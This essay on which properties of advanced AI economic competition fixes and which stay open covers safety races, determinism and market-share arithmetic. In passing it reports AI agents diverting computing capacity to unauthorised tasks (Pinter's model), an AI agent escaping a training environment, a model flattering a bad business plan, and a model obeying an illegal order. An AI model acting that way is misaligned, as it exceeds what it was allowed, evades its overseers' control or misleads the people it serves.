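# Which properties of advanced AI are fixed by economic incentives and which remain open

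## What does it mean for economic incentives to fix a property of AI?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) decide what their systems can do, how those systems behave and when customers get them. But a company that departs from what its rivals do may lose sales, funding or influence. If this competitive pressure leaves developers almost no choice, urging one to build safer AI would achieve little, because a developer that listened would shrink and others would sell what it had declined to sell. If developers have considerable choice, decisions inside a handful of companies could shape the technology for everyone.

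Economic incentives leave developers more room to choose some properties of an AI system than others. A lab that sells a much weaker model than its rivals loses customers, but a lab whose model takes an unusual view on whether moral truths exist may lose none. In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) say that people care intensely about some AI behaviour, such as the production of child sexual abuse material, and hardly at all about what AI systems say on meta-ethics, the theory of what moral claims are. They cite no survey for this judgement, but one observation supports it. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok, the assistants of Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, differ in meaningful ways, and all of them still find users.

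These companies belong to a small group of frontier labs, the firms that train the most capable models of their time. Other developers release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. These models are usually weaker and cheaper, and they limit what a frontier lab can charge or refuse, because a customer who dislikes its terms can use them instead. Governments also buy AI, and they have their own interests in it. *People must remain in control of the future*, a November 2026 statement by OpenAI's leaders, says that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. The whole industry depends on very large investment. A lab has to pay for chips and data centres well before the revenue arrives, so it needs investors who believe that it will keep up with its competitors.

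### A counterfactual test

One way to make the question precise is to suppose that one leading firm chose to build AI without a given property and tried to keep to that choice. If rivals, buyers or investors would undo the choice, the property is fixed. AI would come to have it under almost any decision by a single firm, because deviating costs too much. If the choice would last and continue to affect the AI that people use, the property is open.

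Rivals can undo a firm's choice by winning its customers, so that its unusual product still exists but hardly anyone uses it. Investors can refuse further funding. Buyers can reverse the choice themselves by rewriting the standing instructions that a model receives or by fine-tuning it (training it further on their own examples). MacAskill and Davidson count this among the reasons to doubt that a developer's decisions about character will last. But buyers react only to what they encounter when using a product. Constitutional crises, an example MacAskill and Davidson give, are rare, so developers can learn almost nothing from sales figures about how an AI system ought to behave in one.

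How firmly economic incentives fix a property of AI depends on how far a developer departs from the most profitable choice and for how long. Customers may accept a slightly weaker model but abandon a much weaker one. A lab with cash reserves can sustain a costly choice for a month, even if the same choice would ruin it over five years. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports that the company slowed the scaling of its models in the summer of 2026, with a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). OpenAI remained a leading lab, which is evidence that a lab can keep its position through a two-week pause, but very weak evidence that it could do so through a year-long one. MacAskill and Davidson also argue that if AI progress becomes very fast, markets may not have time to weed out decisions that make only a small or moderate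 difference to profit.

Today's products alone therefore can't show whether economic incentives fix a property. Firms may all make the same choice because they copied each other early on, and an early choice can persist even where people would otherwise prefer a rival design (economists call this lock-in). Firms may also differ only because competition has not yet eliminated the difference. The test is also narrower than technological determinism, the doctrine that technology follows its own course whatever people choose. The test covers economic pressure but not technical limits, such as the possibility that some characters are very hard to train into a model.

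### Five properties

Capability is how difficult a task a system can complete, such as tracing a fault through a large program. Autonomy is how much a system does without a person directing or approving each step. For example, a travel assistant may buy a ticket itself or stop and ask first. Speed of release is how soon a lab starts selling a model once it works, for example within a week or after three months of further testing. Value alignment is how well a system's behaviour fits the aims and interests of its users and of other people. A model that praises a bad business plan because the user seems to want praise is not fully aligned. Interpretability is how well people can find out why a system does what it does, such as why a bank's model rejected a loan application.

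The people who pay for an AI system are only some of the people it affects, so value alignment needs to be split into two kinds. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment, where a system pursues the goals of the person or company that runs it, from social alignment, where it pursues the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one example, a developer called Ted tries to avoid bias in a program that screens job applications by leaving race out of the training data, but the program picks up the bias from names, addresses and schools. Ted did not get what he wanted, so direct alignment failed. In another, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people engaged on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and carries on. Social alignment failed here, because Mark got what he wanted and the harm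 fell on everyone else. If the polarisation had dismayed him, the same model would also have failed at direct alignment.

Social alignment is also harder to specify. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method short of dictatorship can combine many people's preferences into one complete and rational ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore rely on the choices on which a society broadly agrees. By that standard, a company may use AI to take customers from a competitor, even though the competitor loses, because society permits competition, but it may not discriminate unlawfully. The counterfactual test should be applied separately to direct and social alignment, since a buyer who would abandon a system that ignores instructions may keep one that harms strangers.

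### Harm to others and the cost of safety

The polarisation in Mark's case is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the buyer and seller and so does not enter the price. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, written at OpenAI, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) expect many harms from AI to take this form. A car with faulty brakes endangers pedestrians as well as its driver. A biased program for assessing defendants before trial is more likely to hurt the defendants than the court that bought it. The company responsible bears a smaller share of the losses from the worst accidents, because it can lose no more than it owns.

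The safety cost weighs against this. It is the money, time or performance that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Askell and colleagues include spending on data, testing and research, and the head start that a firm loses by releasing later. They also include weaker performance, such as a lower top speed for a self-driving car, and the lost revenue from products that a firm decides not to build.

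Firms earn some return on safety, since customers will pay for a product that does not embarrass them. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one provider of a language model and several competing businesses that build on it, such as travel agencies with customer chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency bears the cost. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because its fees do not capture all of the gain from a safer model. This case is favourable to the market, because Tsoy considers everyday errors that more training data can reduce, excludes catastrophes, and assumes that extra safety training does not make the language model less useful.

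The incentive can fail even when firms themselves suffer from accidents. In an invented example, two labs, A and B, each earn 10 units when they compete on equal terms. Safety work costs a lab 2. If only one lab skips it, that lab releases sooner and takes sales worth 3 from the other. Each lab that skips it also raises the chance of an accident that would damage public trust in both, which adds an expected cost of 2 to each. This example has the structure of the collective action problem that Askell and colleagues describe.

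| | B is cautious | B cuts safety |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A earns 8, B earns 8 | A earns 3, B earns 11 |
| A cuts safety | A earns 11, B earns 3 | A earns 6, B earns 6 |

Both labs do better if both are cautious, when they get 8 each, than if both are careless, when they get 6. But A gains 3 by being careless whatever B does, getting 11 instead of 8 if B is cautious and 6 instead of 3 if B is careless. B faces the same payoffs, so both labs are careless. Let *c* be the cost of safety, *g* the sales that a careless lab takes from a cautious one, and *h* the damage that one lab's carelessness does to each of them. A lab gains by being careless whenever *c* + *g* is greater than *h*, and both labs are worse off careless than cautious whenever 2*h* is greater than *c*.

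The temptation to cut therefore depends largely on *g*, the reward for being early. If *g* is zero, a lab in this example earns 8 against a cautious rival whether it cuts or not, and the temptation disappears. Askell and colleagues assume at least a moderate advantage for whoever comes first, but acknowledge that latecomers do better in many industries. They also list trust between developers as one of the factors that help firms cooperate. Trust is not enough in a single round of this game, because A earns more by cutting even when it is certain that B will be cautious. Trust helps when the same firms meet again and can respond to a rival's carelessness by being careless themselves.

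The table also leaves out harm to the public, because neither firm bears it. If each careless firm causes the public an expected harm of 5, the careless outcome is much worse for society than a drop from 8 to 6.

Investors can face a similar problem. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, models firms that give computing capacity to AI agents, which may divert some of it to tasks the owners never authorised. As agents across the economy divert more capacity, a loss that hits all firms becomes more likely. Investors account for this risk but treat its size as unaffected by their own choices. Under certain conditions, a small coordinated cut in AI capacity would therefore leave people better off. The result depends on how the model is set up, and in Pinter's two-sector example the market invests too little in one sector.

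### Fixed for one firm, open for all

In the table, lab A earns 3 if it alone is cautious, but each lab earns 8 if both are. Incentives therefore rule out caution for either lab acting alone, though the two could still choose it together. A binding rule can make caution the best choice for each lab without making either more virtuous. Suppose the rule makes each careless lab pay for the 5 units of harm it does to the public. Against a cautious rival, carelessness then earns 6 and caution earns 8. Against a careless rival, carelessness earns 1 and caution earns 3.

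Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but Askell and colleagues think they generally don't race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces make them bear more of the cost of failure. In Tsoy's model, a required minimum safety level raises investment in safety, but a strict one lowers profits and might slow adoption or drive the model provider out of the market.

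Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk now rests on the same distinction. The first version, from September 2023, committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to an outside account, GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), separates safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. The company argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

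Anthropic (2026) explains the change by reporting that the safeguards it activated in May 2025, mainly against help with chemical and biological weapons, came at a reasonable cost, but that stronger ones might be impossible without collective action. Its example is security against the most capable state hackers, a standard that a RAND report called "currently not possible". Anthropic has a stake in this assessment, since any company has a motive to describe an expensive promise as impossible. It also concedes in the policy that the situation it fears, in which a cautious developer pauses while careless ones advance, has not yet arisen.

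Some of Anthropic's promises depend on what competitors do. If it has strong evidence that every rival with a highly capable model can make a strong argument that it has catastrophic risk under control, Anthropic promises to match their level of protection, and to delay its own models if necessary. In effect, lab A promises to be cautious as long as it can see that lab B is. But Anthropic expects that it will often lack the information to tell.

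Agreement in principle has been easier to reach. In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, both said that AI development needs to slow down, according to *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026). We would expect this from the payoffs in the table, because both firms prefer mutual caution and saying so does not change the gain from cutting. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models that same month, after an AI agent escaped from a training environment, and that the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost". In November, OpenAI proposed shared limits for all frontier labs. It did not say who would check that labs complied, or what would happen to a lab that did not.

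"All" has to include every firm that could take the customers. Askell and colleagues note that AI companies can relocate fairly easily, so a national rule may lead countries to compete to offer the lightest regulation. If buyers can turn to a foreign lab or download an open-weight model, a rule that binds every lab in one country can leave those labs, as a group, in the same position as A when it alone was cautious.

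## Is the course of technology already determined?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that physical constraints and economic incentives have already settled which technologies people will develop. In their view, even a rule binding every AI developer in the world would only change when a technology arrives. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which still reaches the valley floor if people put barriers in its way.

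The three founded Mechanize, a company that sells automation and aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They have a reason to want the argument to be true, because an engineer who believes that AI will take every job whatever anyone does has less reason to refuse to help build it. But the historical evidence has to be judged separately, and economists were using some of it long before the company existed.

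### From simultaneous inventions to failed bans

The argument starts with how often different people invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to make aluminium, by passing a current through its oxide dissolved in molten cryolite. On 14 February 1876, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and single ones needed special explanation. Barnett and colleagues think large language models fit the pattern. They infer from Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained the model in 2022.

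In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Heilbroner (1967) used simultaneous invention to argue that technology follows a fixed sequence, and tried to explain why it should. A steam engine requires both some knowledge of how steam behaves and an industry that can cast large iron cylinders accurately. Hero of Alexandria described a small steam machine many centuries before James Watt, but it could only be an expensive toy because nobody yet had the metalworking to turn it into a source of power.

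The next premise is that isolated societies converge. When Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519, the Aztecs and the Spanish had developed separately for more than 10,000 years. Yet both irrigated their fields, laid out cities in rectangular grids, used currency and the number zero, and lived under a monarch with a hereditary nobility and tax collectors. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem often has only one efficient solution, which societies will tend to find. They compare this to the evolution of the eye. Vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, evolved eyes separately, yet both have a lens, an iris and a retina.

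Governments have stopped or slowed some technologies, so people who argue that technology's course is determined also have to explain bans. On their account, countries can give up nuclear power because coal, gas and rivers also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and several states built them despite international efforts to prevent it. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. The United States tried to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s, and the effort collapsed within five years as the software spread online.

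Human cloning is a harder case for Barnett and colleagues because no country has developed it. They reply that cloning would take many decades to give anyone a serious advantage and has been feasible for only about one generation. A child cloned today would not start work for about twenty years, so a country that refuses cloning has lost very little so far.

Some writers conclude that when a technology offers a quick and overwhelming advantage, societies may delay or regulate it but can't forgo it. They put AI that replaces workers altogether in this class, because they expect it to be far more useful than AI that only assists workers.

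### Competition as the mechanism

Barnett and colleagues say little about what would make a reluctant society adopt a technology. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, proposed a mechanism in 2015 called military–economic adaptationism. He restated it in a February 2025 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. In his account, the pressure to adopt a new technology comes from competition between groups, not from the technology itself. If one group uses it to gain wealth or military strength, the others can either adopt it too or lose resources to that group.

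Dafoe's main example is Japan. The Tokugawa shoguns took power in the early seventeenth century, gathered the country's gunmakers in one place and paid them not to make guns until, in Dafoe's telling, the country lost the skill. The policy lasted about two hundred years. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived from the United States with steamships and demonstrated their cannon. Within about fifteen years, a revolution had installed a government that set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Japan's choice lasted only as long as stronger powers left it alone. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, doubts that a country on the Asian steppe, without a sea to protect it, would have had nearly as much freedom.

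Competition did end Japan's policy, as a determinist would predict, but the policy lasted two centuries. Even if restraint only delays a technology, the delay can last for several generations.

Competition can also change behaviour without any visible defeat. Dafoe thinks that organisations anticipate competition and copy a rival because they expect to lose if they don't. This makes the theory hard to check in any single case. An executive who claims to have had no choice may be right about the competition, may have misjudged it, or may share the ambitions of the industry. Dafoe concedes that a historian could attribute the same behaviour to an ideology of capitalism or military greatness.

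Dafoe also thinks determinism holds better at large scales than at small ones. Wind explains the ripples on the sea and the Moon explains the tides, so a scientist who studies ripples would be wrong to conclude that the Moon has no effect. Historians who follow engineers day to day find arguments, accidents and dead ends, so they tend to conclude that people shaped the result. Scholars who compare civilisations over centuries see transport getting faster and buildings getting taller, so they tend to conclude that individual choices hardly mattered. Both can be right about what they study, but a scholar who measures only the speed of transport will not notice whether a city chose trams or cars.

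### Arrival, timing and form

Barnett and colleagues expect humanity to develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order, in roughly the same way", whatever it chooses now. This combines claims about arrival (whether a technology comes into use at all), timing, and form (which of several possible versions people end up with), each of which could be true or false separately. For example, someone might be certain that people would eventually have built cars, unsure whether they would have done so in 1890 or 1920, and doubtful that the cars had to run on petrol.

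Simultaneous invention is good evidence that one firm can't prevent a technology by declining to build it, but much weaker evidence that all firms acting together couldn't. If Bell had given up, Gray would have had a telephone to patent that same day. By the same reasoning, a single lab that declined to build a more capable model would hardly affect whether such models exist. But Bell and Gray lived in the same country, drew on the same science and hoped to sell to the same customers, so their rivalry can't show what would have happened if the government had outlawed telephones or if nobody had wanted one.

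Barnett and colleagues largely agree with their critics about timing. They accept that barriers cause delay, and they want engineers to help them finish sooner. In *Technocalvinism*, a reply published by the Cosmos Institute, Drago argues that people who truly believed an outcome was inevitable would not need to recruit for it. But recruiting still makes sense if it brings the outcome sooner. Drago, too, has a commercial interest, as co-founder of Workshop Labs, which is building AI that individuals would control and use to stay competitive at work.

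It is less clear how much choices can change when a technology arrives. Drago argues that several decisions that made little commercial sense brought general-purpose AI forward by decades. Google published the design that today's language models are based on. OpenAI began as a non-profit funded by donors who expected no return, and it released ChatGPT although most people there did not expect it to succeed. As evidence that the effect was decades, Drago cites experts' forecasts of when general AI will arrive, which have shortened tenfold since 2020. The change in forecasts shows how much progress surprised the experts, but not how slow it would have been without the donors. Dafoe's account suggests a smaller effect. The main ideas behind training neural networks came long before computers were cheap enough to make them useful. Once computing was cheap, any PhD student could experiment, so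 someone would probably have made the breakthrough before long.

Even a short delay can be valuable if people use the time. Suppose a method for controlling a dangerous kind of AI takes three years to develop and the AI arrives in two. People would then live with the AI for a year without the method. Delaying the AI by a year would close the gap, and so would developing the method a year faster. Dafoe gives the example of the seat belt, which engineers could have invented before the car, though drivers had to wait decades for it. Researchers worried about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and they may have made it arrive sooner. Dafoe guesses that without them the market might have taken about two years longer to produce it.

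But Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that steering technology in this way is usually much harder than it was with the seat belt. Someone has to spot two workable paths, at least one of which the market is not already pursuing, and predict where each will lead. Anyone who can reliably see even one such path could build a successful business on it.

### Roads without carts

The evidence from isolated societies is weaker than the evidence from rival inventors. Barnett and colleagues list the wheel among the inventions on which separate civilisations converged. Drago points out that people in Mesoamerica, the region of Mexico and Central America where the Aztecs and Maya lived, put wheels on toys but never used them for transport. The Maya had raised, paved roads where they could have used wheels, including one more than sixty miles long. Some historians blame the lack of animals that could pull a cart.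 Drago replies that people can push a wheelbarrow, and that the Incas, who had llamas, loaded goods onto the animals' backs.

These cases count against the claim that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place. Heilbroner had allowed for them by distinguishing the discovery of a machine from its use as a technology, and by claiming a fixed sequence only for societies that want to develop productive technology.

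A determinist can answer that wheeled carts did eventually reach Mexico. Drago objects that a prediction without a time limit can never be proven wrong. Mexico also adopted the carts from Europe, so their arrival doesn't support the idea that isolated societies find the same solutions.

Another answer is that premodern societies are the wrong place to look. In *No True Scotland*, Maas replies that people who exclude inconvenient societies rarely have a principled way of choosing which to keep. If we count only societies with writing, wheels and a bureaucracy as civilisations, then all civilisations converged on these things by definition. If we count only those that led towards industry, we need to know what caused the Industrial Revolution, and historians still disagree about whether it was cheap coal, dense population, the printing press or a culture of improvement. The surviving record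 is also selective. Lightning repeatedly burned down the wooden towers, at least 400 feet tall, that the Kushan built near modern Peshawar in the second century, while stone monuments from the period still stand.

Maas also quotes a later essay in which Heilbroner argued that technical change follows a more predictable path under capitalism than it did in ancient China or Rome. This seems right for AI companies, because they face investors and rivals of a kind that Maya road builders did not. But a determinist who sets aside the Maya example for this reason must also set aside the comparison between the Aztecs and the Spanish, since both concern societies before industrial capitalism. The case for convergence then rests mainly on competition and should be strongest where competition is strong.

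### Technologies that societies held back

Drago objects that the premise on bans shifts during the essay. The early claim is that technologies emerge almost as soon as they become possible, while the later claim is that only technologies with a quick and overwhelming advantage are impossible to stop. Narrowing a claim is legitimate, but if we judge the size of the advantage by whether the technology arrived, no case could count against the claim. A fair test needs a separate estimate of what people gave up by forgoing the technology.

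AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has made such estimates. The figures below come from its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*. Its *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* draws on three case studies by the researcher Jeffrey Heninger. One covers geoengineering, which means deliberately cooling the planet, for example by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere. Another covers human challenge trials, in which researchers give volunteers a vaccine and then deliberately infect them. This gives a result sooner than waiting for them to catch the disease.

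| Technology | Who held back | Estimated value forgone | What held them back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering | Large countries and global organisations | $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century | Scientists and environmental groups opposed the experiments that would have to come first |
| Nuclear power | Some countries | $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year | Local opposition grew into national movements, and accidents strengthened it |
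| Human challenge trials | Drug companies and ethics boards | $1–10 trillion and 100,000–1 million lives for COVID-19 | Boards take the blame for harm to volunteers but not for delay |

The estimates are rough. For nuclear power, AI Impacts elsewhere puts the cost to some countries at tens of billions of dollars a year, above the range in the table. But even the low figures are large enough to matter to a government.

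Nuclear power is the clearest example of a society holding back a working technology for decades. Italy banned it, while France built a large fleet of reactors. In the United States, safety oversight raised the cost of building a plant about tenfold, according to AI Impacts. At first, each doubling of total nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new plants, which slowed development because engineers had fewer chances to learn. In many places, nuclear power still can't compete on price.

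Drago notes that governments subsidised renewable energy, such as solar power, while it was too expensive to compete, and that it now rivals fossil fuels on cost. Barnett and colleagues treat the existence of a good substitute as a given, but the history of solar power suggests that people can decide to pay for one. The choice lasted because buyers no longer had to sacrifice anything to use solar power once it was cheap, which fits Barnett and colleagues' emphasis on incentives.

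AI Impacts' main doubt about its own examples is whether anyone was really tempted. A country that cooled the planet would pay for a benefit that others shared. Pfizer might have earned little from having its vaccine two months earlier, since demand was not changing that fast. Much of the gain from replacing coal with nuclear power is better health for people who would never pay the power company for it. Some of the value was easier to capture, such as the tens of billions of dollars a year the United States could save by making that switch. Overall, AI Impacts can't tell whether the temptation was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion.

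The doubt is serious because Dafoe's mechanism depends on one group gaining an advantage over another. A country that declines to cool the planet does not fall behind a rival that also declines, and if the rival does cool it, both countries get the cooling. The three cases therefore involve much less competitive pressure than their total value suggests.

Barnett and colleagues don't discuss geoengineering or challenge trials, but their replies would largely cover both. Conventional trials substituted for challenge trials and delayed COVID-19 vaccines by perhaps a month or two. Geoengineering, like cloning, would bring most of its benefits later, and AI Impacts is not surprised that nobody has deployed it yet. But the wait for benefits doesn't explain why scientists and campaigners were able to stop even small experiments.

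So the cases are good evidence that social norms, backed by enforceable rules, can hold back something of great value to society, but poor evidence that anyone can hold back a technology that quickly gives its owner an edge over rivals. AI looks more like that kind of technology, and AI Impacts expects its value to be easier to capture than that of geoengineering or nuclear power. Rules on AI may also be harder to enforce, because inspectors can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, while a data centre training an AI model may look much like one updating a search engine.

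Nuclear weapons are closer to a real test, because they give their owner a large advantage and have no substitute. They were built, as Barnett and colleagues stress. But governments have had considerable success in limiting who owns them. Only nine states have nuclear weapons, and many others that could afford to build them have not.

### What convergence shows about form

Even if capable AI was always going to arrive, convergence is much weaker evidence that it had to take a particular form. Barnett and colleagues note that writing appeared on clay in Mesopotamia, papyrus in Egypt and bamboo in China, and they treat these differences as adjustments to local materials. But the scripts also differed, which affected later technology. Chinese printers had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it was much more laborious to use with thousands of characters than with an alphabet.

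The example of the eye has a similar gap. In vertebrates, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit through the retina. In octopuses, the fibres run behind these cells, so there is no blind spot. Both designs work well enough to have lasted for hundreds of millions of years.

Heilbroner suggests that scientific knowledge grew in a similar order in classical Greece, China, the Arab world and modern Europe, but only in "broad outlines" and not in "inner detail". He also quotes a count by the sociologist S. C. Gilfillan, who found 21 basically different means of flying, four ways to make uranium explosive and 20 or 30 ways to control births. Heilbroner takes such clusters as a sign that inventions arrive in sequence rather than at random, but the same list shows how many forms a technology can take once people have the knowledge to build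 it.

A technology's form varies less when one version is far better than the rest. For example, the world's aluminium still comes from the process that Hall and Héroult found in 1886. For many of an AI model's values, probably no version is far better than the rest. As Barnett and colleagues themselves point out, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had tax officials and standing armies but worshipped different gods. An army could serve either religion, just as a developer could train a capable model either to refuse an illegal order from its owner or to carry it out. The independent invention of writing on several continents gives us no reason to expect one rather than the other.

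Values that affect how well a product works are an exception. Dafoe observes that AI assistants must be reasonably safe and aligned to be good products, so developers already have a strong commercial reason to work on both. That reason is much weaker for differences in values customers rarely notice, such as how a model would act in a constitutional crisis.

Such differences can matter a lot. Dafoe gives the example of Paris in the 80,000 Hours interview. The city would have had streets in any case, but planners made its boulevards straight partly so that cavalry could reach rioters quickly. Similarly, even if Barnett and colleagues are right that AI will eventually do every job, that leaves open whether the AI would help its owner break the law.

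## How quickly does competition remove a costly design choice?

Competition took about two centuries to end Japan's policy on guns. A frontier lab can probably keep a costly design choice for much less time. How long depends on how much the choice slows the lab's growth and whether its managers abandon it before the losses appear.

### Survival without foresight

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that profit maximisation, which textbooks often assume, is no guide to action under uncertainty. A manager choosing between two plans faces a range of possible results for each, and only learns how the chosen plan turned out. Alchian thought economists could still predict which kinds of firm would prevail, because the market sorts firms by their results, not their reasoning. In this process, called selection, profitable firms survive and others copy them, while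 firms that make losses disappear.

In Alchian's example, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and they look far-sighted even though they were just lucky. If someone moved the petrol to another road, the traffic would shift there too, although no traveller had changed course.

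A firm can survive without maximizing its profit, as long as it makes some. Its survival depends on how it performs relative to its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if nobody runs as fast as they can. So a safety cost that every lab bears need not drive any of them out of business.

Luck also makes it hard to tell why a firm survived. Alchian borrows a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair stops when both players have won the same number of tosses. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and if players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen pairs would still be playing after a thousand years. There are only a handful of frontier labs to observe, so one lab's success is weak evidence that any particular design choice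 helped it.

AI labs can also survive losses for longer than Alchian's rule implies, because investors fund them in expectation of future profits. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, but it had also committed to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing, so it still depends on growing quickly.

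### The arithmetic of losing share

Suppose some AI products have a safety feature and others lack it. Let *s* be the difference between the two groups' yearly growth rates, where a growth rate is the natural logarithm of the ratio of this year's sales to last year's. For example, if products without the feature double their sales in a year and products with it grow by 96%, *s* is about 0.02.

The odds that a product sold has the feature are the sales of products with it divided by the sales of products without it. If both groups grow exponentially, and sales with the feature grow more slowly by *s* per year, these odds shrink by the factor e^(−*st*) over *t* years. Equivalently, the feature's market share *x* falls at the rate *sx*(1 − *x*), which is fastest when the market is evenly split. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) applies this equation, called the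 replicator equation, to competing types of trader.

A feature with half of the market has odds of 1 to 1, and a feature with 5% has odds of 1 to 19. Falling from 50% to 5% takes ln(19)/*s* years, or about 2.94/*s*.

| Disadvantage *s* per year | Yearly growth with the feature, if rivals double | Time to fall from 50% to 5% | Share after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 96% | 147 years | 49% |
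| 0.2 | 64% | 15 years | 35% |
| 1 | −26% | 2.9 years | 5% |
| 2 | −73% | 1.5 years | 0.2% |

Over three years, only a disadvantage near 1 comes close to eliminating the feature. AI companies' growth rates have differed by more than that, though such a gap would be extraordinary in most industries. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in the year to September 2026, a logarithmic growth rate of 2.5. OpenAI's nearly tripled to $10 billion, a rate of about 1.1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). If that gap of 1.4 persisted, the slower-growing company's design would fall from half of the two companies' combined sales to 5% in about two years.

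The gap did not last that long. OpenAI cut its prices and released stronger models, and in the third quarter both companies grew by nearly half. They also count revenue differently, though this should distort their growth rates less than their totals. More importantly, the gap reflects every difference between the companies, including prices, coding tools and available chips, so it does not measure the cost of any safety feature. It does show that the market can move fast enough to remove a feature within two or three years if that feature alone eliminates most of a lab's growth.

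A lab might not notice at first that its market share is declining. *The law of proportionate growth and its siblings* (2019) explains that a competitor's share rises only while its advantage is above average, even if every competitor is growing. If rivals grew twelvefold a year, as Anthropic did, a product with a disadvantage of 1 would still grow more than fourfold. The lab could stay in business for years while its design had less and less effect on how most people experience AI.

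Much of this speed comes from new spending, as companies mostly added providers instead of replacing them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on language models rose from 12% in 2023 to 40% in 2025, while OpenAI's fell from 50% to 27%, a growth gap of about 0.9 a year. Yet only 11% of corporate teams changed their model provider in the past year, while 66% upgraded to a newer model from a provider they already had.

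New customers' choices can shift market share even if existing customers never switch. In a hypothetical market, two products start the year with 50 customers each, and 60% of new customers choose the one without the safety feature. If the market triples that year, the product with the feature ends with 130 of 300 customers, or 43%. If the market grows by a tenth, it ends with 54 of 110, or 49%. The same mild preference shifts share much faster when the market is growing quickly, so selection among AI products may slow as the industry matures.

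The disadvantage can also change as a feature becomes rarer. In the model of traders, one type's advantage shrinks as that type becomes more common, so both types can persist in a stable mix. If hospitals and banks made up a tenth of the market and bought only AI with a certain safeguard, the safeguard's share would level off near a tenth. With increasing returns, where a product becomes more attractive as more people use it, the decline would speed up.

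### Copying before losing

The formula describes sales moving between products that stay the same. But managers can change their products, so a costly design choice can disappear without any firm shrinking. Alchian expected managers to copy whatever successful firms have in common, partly because nobody can calculate the best course and partly because a manager who fails after breaking with convention has no excuse.

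High transport costs protected the iron ore mines of northern Minnesota from foreign competition, and output stayed at about two tons per worker-hour for decades. Around 1980, Brazilian ore became cheap enough to compete near the Great Lakes. The existing mines loosened work rules that had limited which tasks each worker could do, and by 1985 they produced four tons per worker-hour. In American retail, by contrast, almost all productivity growth came from branches of national chains replacing less efficient single-store firms. Both cases come from the survey *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010).

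AI labs have reacted more like the mines. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap open-weight model close to the frontier. American labs responded in part by releasing open-weight models of their own, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga 2026). They did not wait for sales to fall. Use of closed models, which customers can reach only through the supplier, kept growing over the next eighteen months, though the labs may still have been losing share.

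Investors can move faster still. When another Chinese lab, Moonshot AI, released its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, shares in its rival Zhipu AI fell 35% in two days. Zhipu almost certainly did not lose a third of its customers in that time. Taboga warns that other news also moved markets that week, so the release may not explain the whole fall.

For these reasons the times in the table are often too long. But imitation can also preserve a costly feature. A manager who can't tell which choices made a lab successful may copy all of them, including a safeguard that slowed the lab down.

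### How much inefficiency competition tolerates

Firms in the same industry differ widely in efficiency, which they would not if selection always worked quickly. Syverson's survey reports that within a typical narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as one at the 10th from the same measured labour, capital and materials. In China and India the average ratio is more than 5 to 1. Fox and Smeets found an average ratio of 3.27 across eight Danish industries. These gaps persist, with a plant typically keeping 60 to 80% of its lead or lag, measured in logarithms, from one year to the next.

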